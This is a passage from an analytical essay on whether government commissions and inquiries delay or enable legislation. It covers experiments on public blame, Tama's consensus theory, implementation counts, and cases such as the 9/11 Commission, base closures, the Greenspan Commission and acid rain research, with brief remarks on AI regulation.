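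Sweden's experience favours the more constructive view of commissions. A report for the Scottish Parliament attributes the country's heavy use of inquiries before legislation to small ministries with limited capacity, agencies that ministers cannot direct, frequent minority governments and strong interest groups. Under those conditions, a government that skipped the inquiry would often lack the staff to draft the law or the votes to pass it.

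### How the public responds

Even if an inquiry does not reduce press coverage, it might still protect the minister by changing what people think. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, tested this in two online experiments with 474 British respondents. They all read a news story about a fictional arthritis drug that had harmed patients after the health department approved it. The drug was modelled on a real one, Opren.

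In one experiment, half the respondents also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to lead a public inquiry. They held the minister just as responsible as the other half, who read nothing about the minister's response (p = .95). The inquiry therefore did not reduce blame for the original failure, but the experiment did not test whether appointing one brings less blame than openly refusing to.

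The other experiment tested reactions to a verdict. Respondents read a statement from either a politician or a judge-led inquiry that either cleared the department or criticised it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan asked them to rate the statement's bias on a ten-point scale and reversed the scores to measure its credibility.

| Source of the verdict | Credibility if it clears the department | Credibility if it criticises the department |
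|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| Public inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |

Respondents found an inquiry much more credible than a politician only when it criticised the government. Critical statements raised the average responsibility that respondents assigned from 6.97 to 7.69, but the effect did not differ significantly between inquiries and politicians.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan saw the same pattern in Lord Hutton's inquiry into the 2003 death of David Kelly, a scientist who advised the Ministry of Defence. Commentators praised Hutton's independence while they expected a damaging report. After the report largely cleared the government, 55 percent in a YouGov poll called it a whitewash and 26 percent called it judicious and balanced. In the same poll, 54 percent wanted another judicial inquiry, this one into the Iraq war.

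The experiments did not use a representative sample, though Sulitzeanu-Kenan adjusted for sex and voting intention. Respondents also read about only one failure and found criticism of the department more accurate than praise, so the results might have differed for a story in which officials had behaved well.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan drew on these results to propose a reason why critics might let an issue drop after a commission is appointed. Opposition politicians, victims' groups and journalists may agree to a pause because they hope an official body will confirm what they already believe. If the report disappoints them, the government has still gained time. If the same is true in a legislature, a commission with credible members could quiet a bill's supporters better than a weak one, because they would have more to hope for from its report. Nobody has tested the idea directly, and the press study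 found no extra drop in coverage that such a pause would explain.

American evidence also suggests that appointing a commission does little to change public opinion. *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) reports four survey experiments comparing presidents who acted alone with presidents who used a commission. One concerned President Barack Obama's Task Force on 21st Century Policing, which had recommended independent investigations when police kill civilians. The researchers' article in The Conversation describes four groups of respondents who read about the same policy. The summaries credited it to the federal government, to Obama, to Obama on the task force's recommendation, or to Obama with an added description of the co-chairs' expertise.

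Readers who learned of the commission did not support Obama's handling of the issue more than those who read that he had acted alone. They also saw little difference between police departments and independent investigators in their ability to review such killings fairly. Miller and Reeves found that approval was the same whether the commission helped form a policy or carry it out. All four experiments involved Obama, so the results might differ for other presidents.

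This is discouraging for a president who hopes that experts will win over the public, but it helps one who wants to avoid acting. If people approve of handing a question to a commission about as much as they approve of action, a president can appear to be addressing the question without losing much approval. That fits the worked example's assumption that c′, the blame for appointing a commission, can be low. The policing experiment doesn't measure c′, though, because none of its groups read about a president who refused to act.

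### Deferral without faster fading

The deferral argument does not depend on the claim that commissions take an issue out of public view. Coverage of the British events fell sharply within two to three weeks whether or not there was an inquiry. A gatekeeper who expects blame to fade needs only a respectable way to wait, and a commission can provide one even if it has no effect on how fast people lose interest.

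If most of the coverage disappears within weeks even without a commission, few legislatures can draft, amend and pass a complicated law before it does. This weakens the argument, which critics often make, that a commission wasted a moment when public anger would have forced a law through. Their argument is strongest when a bill was already close to a vote, because the commission could then have delayed it past the only weeks in which its supporters might have won.

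## How commissions build agreement, and how often laws follow

A commission cannot stop a bill from passing if the bill would have failed anyway. Defenders of commissions point out that many bills have no chance of passing, even when most legislators want something done, because the people who want change disagree about what form it should take. Tama's theory of how commissions help starts from that situation.

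### From private talks to a shared proposal

A reform in Washington faces party conflict, disputes between agencies over authority, and a Senate where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate and overcome a filibuster. Tama argues that commissions can overcome these obstacles because they have a political credibility that Congress and the executive branch lack. This credibility comes from having independent, prominent members from both parties, and Tama thinks it usually matters more than the members' technical knowledge.

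Many commissioners have retired from office. James Baker, a former secretary of state who co-chaired the Iraq Study Group, told Tama that "has-beens" are useful because they have "no political ax to grind". In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), Tama describes commissioners deliberating in private for dozens of hours, while members of congressional committees rarely deliberate or socialise with one another. Slade Gorton, a Republican on the 9/11 Commission, recalled that ties inside the group came to matter more than ties outside it. When a Republican attorney general blamed Jamie Gorelick, a Democratic commissioner, for failed counterterrorism policies, the Republican commissioners were especially quick to defend her. Gorton and others also decided against writing minority opinions, which he attributed to satisfaction and respect for one another.

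Tama adds that commissioners have selfish reasons to agree. A senator who breaks with a committee gets publicity and has other ways to shape policy. Most commissioners can shape policy only through their report, and they know that a split would weaken it. More than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied issued unanimous reports.

Commissioners can reach unanimity by leaving things out. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to work out a strategy against cyberattacks. Its members weighed whether each divisive proposal was worth the minority views it would provoke, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. A unanimous report may therefore recommend less than most of its signatories wanted. Some panels never agree. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which had six Democratic appointees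 and four Republican ones, approved its report on party lines, according to the legal website Just Security.

The last step in Tama's theory is how a nonbinding report can change votes. When such different people agree unanimously, politicians take this as a sign that the proposal is sound and that they can support it without much risk. Legislators who each preferred a different reform then settle on that one. Tama calls the shared proposal a focal point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to.

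Suppose that after an intelligence failure 35 senators want a new agency, 30 want to give an existing agency more power, and 35 want no change. The 65 who want reform would all take either plan over nothing, so either could pass. But each group holds out, hoping the other will give way, and neither plan gets the 60 votes it needs. Then a panel of Democrats and Republicans unanimously recommends the new agency. The 30 senators who preferred the other plan can no longer expect the new agency's supporters to give way, and respected members of their own party have signed the recommendation, so they vote for it. The new agency passes with 65 votes, even if the panel didn't convince anyone that it was the better plan.

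In the earlier gatekeeper example, a majority already agreed on a law, and a commission mostly hindered it. Here the two groups might have held out for years without a commission, so the law passes sooner with one and the added delay is negative. But a report doesn't help if too few people want change. If only 45 senators want any reform, they are 15 votes short even if they all agree.

Commissions that work this way do more to build agreement than to provide information. Reviewing Tama's book in the forum *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), Glenn Hastedt asked where commissions get their ideas and traced the 9/11 Commission's main proposal, a director of national intelligence, back to at least 1971. Tama replied that most commission proposals are old, and that a panel often adds "a veneer of bipartisan credibility" that wins them support. On Tama's account,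 legislators who create a commission may already have the facts, and even the proposal, and need only a version that both parties will sign.

Researchers disagree about what makes commissions credible. *Fixing the national security state*, a Cambridge doctoral dissertation on the Iraq Study Group and the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, attributes their credibility to the investigation and an aggressive professional staff, not to the members' stature. If so, a working group of eminent experts with no investigators would lack part of what made the 9/11 Commission persuasive. The public may not be impressed either way. In experiments by Miller and Reeves, people thought a commission's policies were no more effective than those a president adopted alone. If unanimity is a useful signal, it is probably useful to politicians rather than the public.

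The investigations of the 11 September attacks allow a rough comparison between a commission and ordinary committees. The House and Senate intelligence committees investigated first. Their members split along party lines over blame, as Tama wrote for Good Authority, a political science site, and some wrote harsh dissents. The 9/11 Commission, made up of five Democrats and five Republicans who had all left office, reported unanimously, though it could build on the recommendations the committees had issued 19 months earlier.

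### How often governments act on the proposals

Thomas Wolanin made the first systematic count in 1975 by tracing the government's response to 99 presidential commissions. Tama examined all 51 national security commissions that reported from 1981 to 2006. In *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, Light (2013) rated the impact of 100 federal investigations that congressional committees and commissions conducted between 1945 and 2012. In her 2007 book *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart tracked every unclassified proposal for reforming American intelligence agencies from 1991 to 2001.

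| Count | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wolanin, as reported by Tama | Executive or Congress acted on an important recommendation | About half of 99 commissions |
| Tama, executive panels formed after a crisis, as reported by FDD | Share of recommendations implemented | About half |
| Tama, panels formed without a crisis, as reported by FDD | Share of recommendations fully adopted | About 31 percent |
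| Light, commissions | Investigation had "a great deal" of impact | 25 percent |
| Light, all other investigations | Investigation had "a great deal" of impact | 13 percent |
| Zegart, in *Spying Blind* | Agencies fully implemented the proposal | 35 of 340 (10 percent) |

Wolanin's test is easy to pass. A commission that made 40 proposals passes if the government acted on one important proposal, even if only by executive order. None of the counts measures how often a legislature passes a law because a commission recommended it.

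Tama measured influence in two ways. One was whether the government adopted a panel's main proposals, wholly or in part, within two years. For the other, Tama interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials and asked them to rate a panel's impact from one (none) to five (very large). The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 panel on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. The median was 2.95.

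Loch Johnson, another reviewer in the forum by Holsti and colleagues, doubted these ratings because the number of interviews per commission ranged from two to twenty, with a median of six. The Bremer Commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although Tama himself reports that the government adopted none of its main proposals over the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, though Johnson credits it with several quiet but lasting changes inside the agencies. Johnson had worked for Aspin-Brown and may have favored it, but the Bremer score is still odd. Tama answered that officials' ratings capture influence that a list of adopted proposals misses. But some raters had taken part in the commissions they were rating, which gave them a reason to be generous.

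The gap between about half and 31 percent is also hard to interpret, because the more successful panels both followed a crisis and were created by the executive branch. The 19 points therefore cannot all be credited to the crisis.

Light's list includes about 26 commissions, so the 25 percent is six or seven panels. That is too few to rule out luck, though Light's statistical analysis, which accounted for other features of each investigation, also linked commissions to greater impact. The best predictor of impact was durability, meaning that investigators kept drawing attention to their findings until someone acted on them. Of the highly durable investigations, 43 percent had a great deal of impact, while none of the least durable did. However, Light assigned both scores, and it is easy to remember an investigation as durable if reforms followed it. Bipartisan investigations had more impact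 than partisan ones but were less durable once Light allowed for other factors, apparently because they attracted less attention. Tama's theory leaves out this drawback of consensus.

Zegart's numbers are the bleakest. Agencies took no action on 268 of the 340 proposals and fully implemented only 35, about 10 percent. Several of those 35 merely asked for more study. But only six of the twelve bodies that made the proposals were commissions, and the rest included think tanks, House committee staff and the FBI. The six commissions made 97 of the proposals, so the 10 percent rate mostly describes other kinds of study.

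The proposals were not obviously bad. In *9/11*, a blog post about the book, Zegart (2007) notes that 84 percent of them concerned four problems, including poor information sharing, that investigators identified again after the attacks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2002) and its House counterpart also concluded that the government had not carried out some of the most significant reforms earlier commissions had proposed. In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*, Zegart (2005) blames the agencies' failure to adapt on the nature of bureaucracies, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government. Tama attributes part of the disagreement with Zegart to how each measures success, since putting a reform into practice is harder than adopting it. Tama also points out that the intelligence commissions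 of the 1990s did not follow a major crisis.

Even a single commission's success rate depends on what counts as implementation. FDD, which houses the Solarium Commission's successor body, says three-quarters of the commission's proposals had been implemented after five years. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, counts only 35 percent of the original 82 proposals as fully implemented and another 34 percent as close to it. The fully implemented share had been 48 percent a year earlier, but nearly a quarter of those proposals lost that status as agencies lost leaders and funding. A count taken two years after a report can therefore include reforms that do not last.

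### When commissions have most influence

*The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the statistical chapter of Tama's book, finds support for the predictions that commissions have more influence when they follow a crisis, when the executive branch creates them and when their mandate is narrow.

A crisis makes the status quo unpopular. In the Senate example, it moves people out of the group that wants no change, so the commission only has to settle which change to make. The executive branch can appoint a panel quickly, and its panels tend to be less polarised, so they can report while the pressure for reform lasts. Congress has nevertheless become the main source of new commissions, creating 29 of the 45 national security panels formed between 1993 and 2011. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and to campaign for their proposals.

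Two panels created after al-Qaeda bombed American embassies in Africa in August 1998 fit the theory. The State Department's Crowe Panel reviewed only those attacks, and it led to important upgrades in embassy security. Congress created the Bremer Commission to look at terrorism generally, and it did not lead to reform. Because the panels differed in both creator and scope, comparing them can't show which mattered more.

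The importance of crises explains Tama's finding that panels formed to deflect pressure lead to more reform than panels formed to change policy. A president who wants to deflect pressure is already under pressure. The scandal that makes a commission attractive also makes the existing rules hard to defend, and they may still be hard to defend when the report arrives. In the gatekeeper example, the blame for open refusal, c, was high when the gatekeeper chose a commission, and a unanimous report can raise it further. The sponsor of an agenda commission may sincerely want reform, but without a crisis has little leverage over other politicians. *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War* (2011), the last chapter of Tama's book, concludes that the usual cynicism about commissions is justified for agenda commissions but not for crisis commissions.

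One exception is the Solarium Commission. Congress created it without a crisis and gave it a broad subject, yet within two years the government had at least partly implemented 58 percent of its proposals. FDD attributes this partly to luck, since neither party had fixed positions on cybersecurity. It also credits choices that other commissions could copy, including having four sitting members of Congress serve as commissioners and having staff turn 54 of the 82 proposals into draft legislation that lawmakers could use at once.

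### Four commissions

President Bush appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission on weapons intelligence to relieve political pressure, and it owed its influence to his power over agencies. He told agency heads to report their plans for each proposal to Frances Fragos Townsend, the White House homeland security adviser, who then pressed those who resisted. The report gave Bush a reason to overrule officials in a turf dispute. *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, a later article by Tama, describes commissions more generally as useful tools for presidents who want to assert power over agencies. A governor facing a divided legislature can't use a report in quite the same way, because legislators don't take orders from the governor.

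The Hart-Rudman Commission reported in January 2001 that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years, and proposed a homeland security agency. The New York Times ran no articles on its warnings, according to Johnson, and Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined a briefing. After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the co-chairs to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. By November 2002 the Department of Homeland Security existed, with about 180,000 employees from 22 organisations. A congressional aide told Tama that the department wouldn't exist if the commission hadn't. The commission's design was ready when the crisis came. Its report had failed for eight months, and only the politics around it changed before it succeeded.

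The 9/11 Commission met only one of Tama's three conditions, because it had a broad mandate and Congress created it over the Bush administration's opposition, but it has the highest score in the study. Its July 2004 report proposed a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the changes, but public support was strong and Congress passed them that year. The commissioners lobbied hard, and after the commission disbanded they used private money to keep lobbying and to issue report cards on the government's progress. In 2011 they judged that the government had implemented 32 of their 41 recommendations to some degree, according to The Washington Times (2011).

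Congress adopted only part of the main proposal. After complaints from the Defense Department, lawmakers left the new director without much power over budgets and personnel. The proposal still counts as a success if partial adoption is included.

President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission after riots in Detroit and other cities in 1967. Its report blamed white institutions for creating and maintaining the ghetto and implied that Johnson's social programmes weren't working. It sold more than two million copies but, by Tama's account, produced no significant change in policy. Light gave the investigation nine out of eleven points for quality but rated its impact as only "some". A crisis, a presidential appointment and enormous publicity are therefore not enough to ensure reform. Few politicians wanted the reforms the commission called for, and a commission's proposals can serve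 as a focal point only for people who already want to act.

### Did the commissions cause the changes?

Some scholars are more sceptical of commissions. The law professor Mark Fenster wrote in 2008 that their influence seems to range "from marginal to nil" and that their proposals rarely become law or regulation. Kitts (2005), in *Presidential Commissions and National Security*, examines five panels, from the Pearl Harbor inquiry to the 9/11 Commission, and describes commissions as a way for presidents to defuse crises, deflect criticism and keep control of policy.

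These views conflict with Tama's less than they seem. Kitts mainly explains why presidents appoint commissions, and Tama agrees that they often do so to escape pressure. Fenster counts only adoption into law or regulation, while Wolanin and Tama also count executive action. Fenster grants that the 9/11 Commission directly influenced significant legislation but doubts that this was healthy. The abstract in Legal History Blog's *Fenster on The 9/11 Commission and Institutional Form* (2008) recommends the commission as a model for forcing the executive branch to disclose information. Fenster finds it less attractive as a model for making policy, because a body with little accountability can make mistakes that then unduly influence Congress. Tama's measures cannot settle this, since they record whether the government adopted a proposal, not whether it was good.

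It is harder to tell whether commissions cause reform. Tama's data set, which the author later extended to January 2009 and released as *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013), contains only commissions. It can show that those formed after a crisis do better than others, but not what happens after a crisis when nobody appoints a commission. Governments might have reformed just as much without one. If presidents tend to appoint commissions after the worst disasters, much as British ministers appointed inquiries into the most heavily covered events, reform would follow those commissions more often even if their reports made no difference.

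The case studies offer better evidence of causation, because Tama asked officials what would have happened otherwise. In the Robb-Silberman case, people on both sides of the dispute agreed that the report was decisive. The claim that the homeland security department would not exist without the Hart-Rudman Commission is weaker, since someone else might well have proposed a similar agency after 11 September.

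A count of adopted proposals is also a poor measure of delay. Under Tama's two-year test, a reform that comes 22 months after a report, as the homeland security department did, counts the same as one that comes after three months. Tama applies the test even more loosely to the Iraq Study Group. Bush rejected its main proposals in 2006, but Tama credits it with influence because Barack Obama based a campaign plan on them and carried out that plan as president. Hastedt thought this claim went too far. Even if Tama is right, the proposals waited years for a new president, and supporters of a bill who had agreed to hold off for a report would hardly consider that a success.

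Tama's evidence also comes entirely from national security. Tama expects the theory to hold for other subjects, and Wolanin's and Light's studies, which include domestic commissions, give some support. But Tama also notes that changes to foreign policy and security agencies rarely affect most Americans directly, whereas the 2010 fiscal commission proposed tax increases and spending cuts that were bound to provoke opposition. AI regulation falls between the two. Safety duties on developers place little burden on most voters, but they give a few large companies a strong reason to lobby. FDD lists the pandemic's disruption of lobbying in 2020 among the reasons the Solarium proposals became law so quickly, and a commission on AI can't count on a similar disruption.

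## Deadlines, defaults and guaranteed votes

A commission's report usually goes to a legislature where doing nothing is the easiest course. In the gatekeeper example, a committee chair who preferred weak rules kept them by ignoring the report. A forcing mechanism ensures that the report leads to a decision. It may be a guaranteed vote, a hard deadline or a default, meaning an outcome that takes effect unless lawmakers act. Each changes who benefits when lawmakers do nothing.

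The base-closure commissions and the Greenspan Commission worked under strong forcing mechanisms. The other four cases in the table had weak ones or none.

| Case | Start | Report | Law | If nobody had acted | Who gained from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base closures, 1988 round | May 1988 | December 1988 | October 1988, making the list take effect by default | Bases on the list would have closed | Members of Congress with surplus bases, until the law passed |
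| Greenspan Commission | December 1981 | January 1983 | April 1983 | Pension payments would have been late from mid-1983 | Republicans, until the November 1982 elections |
| Fiscal commission | February 2010 | December 2010 | None | Existing taxes and spending would have continued, as they did | Opponents of tax rises and of benefit cuts |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | May 2009 | January 2011 | July 2010, before the report | Existing financial rules would have continued | Nobody, because Congress did not wait |
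| Acid rain research programme | June 1980 | 1991 | November 1990, before the final report | Existing pollution limits would have continued | Power companies burning high-sulphur coal |
| English social care reviews | December 1997 | March 1999 and July 2011, with another due by summer 2027 | May 2014, but its cap on costs never took effect | People with savings would have gone on paying for their own care, as they do | Ministers who would have had to raise the money |

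### Base closures: a list that took effect by default

By the late 1980s the United States had far more military bases than it needed, and Congress had made them almost impossible to close. A 1977 law required the Defense Department to give notice of each proposed closure and report on its economic, environmental and strategic consequences. Kenneth Mayer, a political scientist writing for the Cato Institute in 1999, says Congress also banned some studies of closures and barred spending on particular closures. According to Twight's *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism*, no major closure went ahead between 1977 and 1988, although the department had recommended hundreds of closures and cutbacks that might have saved $2 billion to $5 billion a year.

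Mayer's best example is a dairy farm that the Navy opened in 1911, after contaminated milk caused typhoid at the Naval Academy. The Navy tried to close the farm in 1965, when commercial dairies were cheaper, but Congress passed a law forbidding the closure and did not lift the ban until 1998.

The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* attributes the deadlock to the uneven spread of gains and losses. A closure could take thousands of jobs from one district, while its savings were spread across all taxpayers. The first list of closures, in 1988, was expected to save about $694 million a year, or less than $3 per American, which few voters would notice. Members of Congress therefore had good reason to protect one another's bases.

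Members of Congress also distrusted the Defense Department. In 1986, when Congress asked for budget cuts, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger offered to close three bases, each in the district of a leading Democrat. Members wanted closures in general, but they could not choose the bases themselves and would not let the department do it.

The defense secretary chartered a commission on 3 May 1988, and Congress gave it legal force on 24 October. Its report of 29 December recommended closing 86 bases, partly closing 5 and realigning 54 others, according to GAO, the congressional auditor then called the General Accounting Office. The list would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it.

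A 1990 law added steps to the procedure for three more rounds, in 1991, 1993 and 1995. The defense secretary proposed a list, and the commission could add or remove bases. The President could accept the commission's list or send it back, but could not edit it. Congress then had 45 days to reject the whole list. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) describes how the rules kept a resolution of disapproval from stalling. If the armed services committee did not report the resolution within 20 days, it went to the floor automatically. Debate could last two hours at most, and nobody could offer amendments.

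Opponents of a list were therefore almost certain to get a vote and lose it. Suppose a list closed bases in 60 of the 435 House districts. Members from those districts would need 158 more votes to pass the resolution rejecting it. The President, having just approved the list, would probably veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the House, they would need 230 more votes, all from members whose districts would lose no bases.

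No resolution to reject a base closure list came close to passing, so members could fight for their bases in public without stopping the closures. The House voted 381 to 43 against rejecting the 1988 list, 364 to 60 against rejecting the 1991 list and 343 to 75 against rejecting the 1995 list. The Senate voted 83 to 12 against rejecting the 1993 list. Frank Tejeda, whose San Antonio district was about to lose a large base, described his own speech against the 1995 list as something like a "primal scream".

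The default mattered more here than the guaranteed vote. Either chamber can change its own procedures, even those written into a statute, and the House did so twice. In 2005 it decided that only the majority leader, or someone the leader chose, could call up the resolution. But neither chamber could cancel the default this way, because that required a new law, which the President could veto.

GAO's *Military Bases* (1997) counts decisions to close 97 of 495 major domestic installations in the four rounds up to 1995. The timing is good evidence that the procedure caused the closures. The Defense Department could hardly close anything before 1988, closed many bases while the special laws were in force, and lost the ability to do so when they expired. But the laws also lifted the 1977 requirements, so the timing cannot show how much of the change came from the commissions. One episode suggests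 that lifting the requirements alone would not have been enough. When Defense Secretary Richard Cheney issued his own list in 1990, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee rejected it as aimed at Democratic districts and said that only another commission could draw up a fair list.

### Why few other issues fit

Base closure suits a forced decision unusually well. According to Mayer, Congress tolerated forced decisions on closures because members already agreed that some bases had to close, leaving only the question of which, and because they trusted the commissions to be reasonably objective. The question was also narrow. A panel can compare two air bases by the same criteria, but it has no such criteria for choosing between transit subsidies and student aid.

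By the early 1990s members of Congress had proposed similar procedures for Medicare, campaign finance, farm offices and much else, but none produced significant results. Mayer attributes this to Congress giving outside bodies less power as their subjects get broader. If so, lawmakers will refuse a forcing mechanism on the very questions where they are most likely to ignore a commission's report.

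Even for base closures, the arrangement depended on trust. In 1995 the commission voted to close two Air Force maintenance centres, Kelly in San Antonio and McClellan near Sacramento, which together had about 23,000 civilian jobs. Texas and California were important to President Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996. Clinton could not take the two bases off the list, so he approved it and announced a plan to keep most of the jobs there by transferring the work to private contractors. Many members of Congress thought this broke the bargain, and Congress refused new rounds of closures in 1997, 1998 and 1999.

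Congress later authorised a round for 2005, which showed another drawback of an all-or-nothing list. Members who doubted particular items could not remove them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, the round's one-time costs rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, and the original estimates overstated savings by as much as 67 percent. The department asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017, and Congress refused each time.

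Mayer also objects on principle that a largely unaccountable body made the decisions. Some members of Congress had made a similar complaint at the start, calling the law an abdication of its responsibilities. The complaint would be stronger for AI regulation. Congress had set the goal and the criteria for base closures, but a commission on AI would also have to choose the goal, because legislators disagree about whether there should be rules and how strict they should be.

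### Social Security: the money was running out

The Greenspan Commission had no guaranteed vote and no written default, but the trust fund that pays Social Security pensions was about to run out of money. President Ronald Reagan appointed the commission in December 1981, after an administration proposal to cut benefits had failed to win support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*.

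Several people who knew the commission well dispute its reputation as a success. Robert Ball, a former head of the Social Security Administration, represented the Democratic House Speaker, Tip O'Neill, on it. His *The Greenspan Commission* describes how the panel deadlocked. The members chosen by Democrats wanted to bring forward tax increases that Congress had already scheduled, and those chosen by Republicans wanted mainly to reduce benefits. The panel met nine times in 1982 and agreed on the size of the problem but not on a solution, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Social Security Reform Lessons from the Greenspan Commission*.

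Bethell (2009) writes in *Beware of Commissions Bearing Gifts* that the media widely saw the commission as a way to get Reagan and congressional Republicans past the 1982 midterm elections without a fight over pensions. Whatever its purpose, the commission gave them a reason not to propose cuts before the elections.

After the election, nobody gained from further delay. The fund could run out as early as August 1983, according to the Social Security Administration's *National Commission on Social Security Reform (aka The Greenspan Commission)*, and beneficiaries might then have gone weeks without payment. On 23 December Reagan moved the commission's reporting date to 15 January, according to an order in the Social Security Administration's *Greenspan Commission*. A small group that included a few commissioners and four White House aides, among them chief of staff James Baker, negotiated the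 deal in January. Twelve of the fifteen commissioners endorsed the result, which combined tax increases with benefit cuts. The report went to the President and Congress on 20 January, and Reagan signed the law on 20 April.

Penner points out in *Myth and Reality of the Safety Net* that the House added a gradual rise in the retirement age through a floor amendment. Congress could therefore amend the package freely and still pass it within three months. It did not need an all-or-nothing vote because both parties expected disaster if they failed. Penner also reports Greenspan's later view that the compromise depended on a quiet agreement between Reagan and O'Neill.

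The commission's share of the credit is hard to determine. Kingson, in *Two Commissions Lessons for the proposed debt commission*, says that it helped set the stage but the core of the deal came from talks outside it. Congress would almost certainly have passed something by the summer of 1983 without a commission, so it probably added almost no delay. But a deadline of this sort guarantees only some decision, and Congress could have met it with a stopgap. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the 1983 changes kept the system solvent until the early 2030s. If Congress passed those changes instead of a stopgap because of the commission, it improved the law without bringing it forward.

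### The fiscal commission: three votes short

In January 2010 the Senate considered creating a commission on the federal deficit whose proposals Congress would have had to vote on without amendments. The plan failed because it received 53 votes, with 46 against, and needed 60. In February President Barack Obama set up a weaker version by executive order, led by Alan Simpson, a former Republican senator, and Erskine Bowles, a former White House chief of staff. A president cannot order Congress to vote, and Democratic leaders in Congress promised a vote only if 14 of the commission's 18 members supported its report.

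Eleven of the 18 commissioners voted for the package, three short of the 14 that Obama's order required to approve a final report and that would have triggered the promised vote in Congress. Blahous, who had been executive director of an earlier presidential commission, thought that an 11 to 7 vote for such a bold package surpassed all reasonable expectations. Eleven of 18 is 61 percent, roughly the share needed to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Obama's order set a harder test than Congress would have applied.

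Tama blames the split partly on Obama's choice of members, since 12 of the 18 were serving in Congress and faced the usual pressure from their parties. The threshold made this worse, because five members who disliked the package could stop it from reaching Congress, and their colleagues never had to take a position. The reporting date of 1 December, a month after the midterm elections, also kept the proposals out of the campaign.

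A guaranteed vote might not have saved the commission's recommendations. In March 2012 the House voted on a budget modelled on the commission's plan and rejected it by 382 to 38. A year earlier, sixty-four senators had signed a letter urging Obama to support measures like the commission's, but signing it did not commit them to any particular tax increase. The House vote came in an election year, after the plan had lost whatever momentum it had, so it understates the support the plan might have had in December 2010, but the margin was very large. If nobody acted, taxes and spending went on as before, with no date on which payments would stop.

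Congress has also tried to penalize its own inaction. In August 2011 it gave 12 of its members until late November to agree on deficit reduction, guaranteed their proposals a vote without amendments, and set about $1.2 trillion in automatic cuts if they failed. They reached no agreement, and the cuts began in March 2013, though Congress later eased them several times. Each party had evidently preferred the cuts to the other's terms. Mayer describes the same weakness in the Gramm-Rudman budget law of the 1980s, which imposed automatic cuts if Congress missed its deficit targets. When the cuts came close, legislators postponed the targets, left some programmes out of the calculation and then raised the targets.

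Lawmakers can usually repeal a default that a majority comes to dislike. The base-closure default survived because most members were content with it. Social Security's insolvency was harder to escape because Congress could not eliminate the shortfall without finding money to cover it.

### The financial crisis: a law that came before the report

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had no forcing mechanism, but it did not delay legislation. Congress created it in May 2009 to find the causes of the crisis. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses and could compel testimony, according to a survey of commissions for Just Security, introduced by Andy Wright. Congress did not ask it for recommendations, and legislators went ahead without it. They heavily revised a plan that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had drawn up in 2009, and Obama signed the result, the Dodd-Frank Act, on 21 July 2010.

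The commission was due to report that December. Blahous writes that a majority of its members refused to meet the deadline, and the report came out in January 2011, six months after the law.

Legislators passed a very long law before their own investigators had explained what went wrong. That was a drawback, but waiting would probably have been worse. Only six Republicans in Congress voted for the final bill, and Republicans won control of the House in the November 2010 elections. A bill held until January 2011 would have faced a House whose new leaders opposed it.

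### Ten years of acid rain research

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations turns into acid that can fall as rain hundreds of miles away. The Acid Precipitation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 30 June 1980 as part of a larger energy law, set up a task force of federal agencies to run a ten-year research programme on the problem. The act did not require any decision when the research ended.

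Through the 1980s the Reagan administration answered demands for pollution cuts by saying the science was not settled, and bills to require the cuts stalled. The delay benefited power companies in the Midwest and the mines that sold them high-sulphur coal, but harmed the north-eastern states and Canada, where much of the acid fell.

The law passed after the offices that could block it changed hands. In January 1989 George H. W. Bush, who had campaigned on environmental promises, became president, and George Mitchell of Maine replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Bush proposed a bill that year and signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on 15 November 1990. The research programme published its final assessment in 1991.

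Because Congress acted before the final report, the missing science cannot have been the main obstacle. The programme also did not necessarily delay the law by ten years, since a bill passed in 1985 would have had to get past Reagan and the coal-state members with or without the research. The programme made their refusal easier to defend, which could have added anything from no delay to several years. The law aimed to cut emissions by ten million tons a year from 1980 levels, so each extra year may have meant as much as ten million tons of additional pollution.

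The wait may also have produced a better law. A leading 1983 bill would have required 50 of the most polluting power stations to install scrubbers, expensive machines that remove sulphur from smoke. The 1990 law instead capped power stations' total emissions and let companies trade permits. Many switched to low-sulphur coal, and they met the limits for much less than officials and industry had forecast. The programme's surveys also gave legislators a more accurate picture of the damage, which was real but less widespread than some had feared. About 4 percent of lakes in the surveyed regions were acidic.

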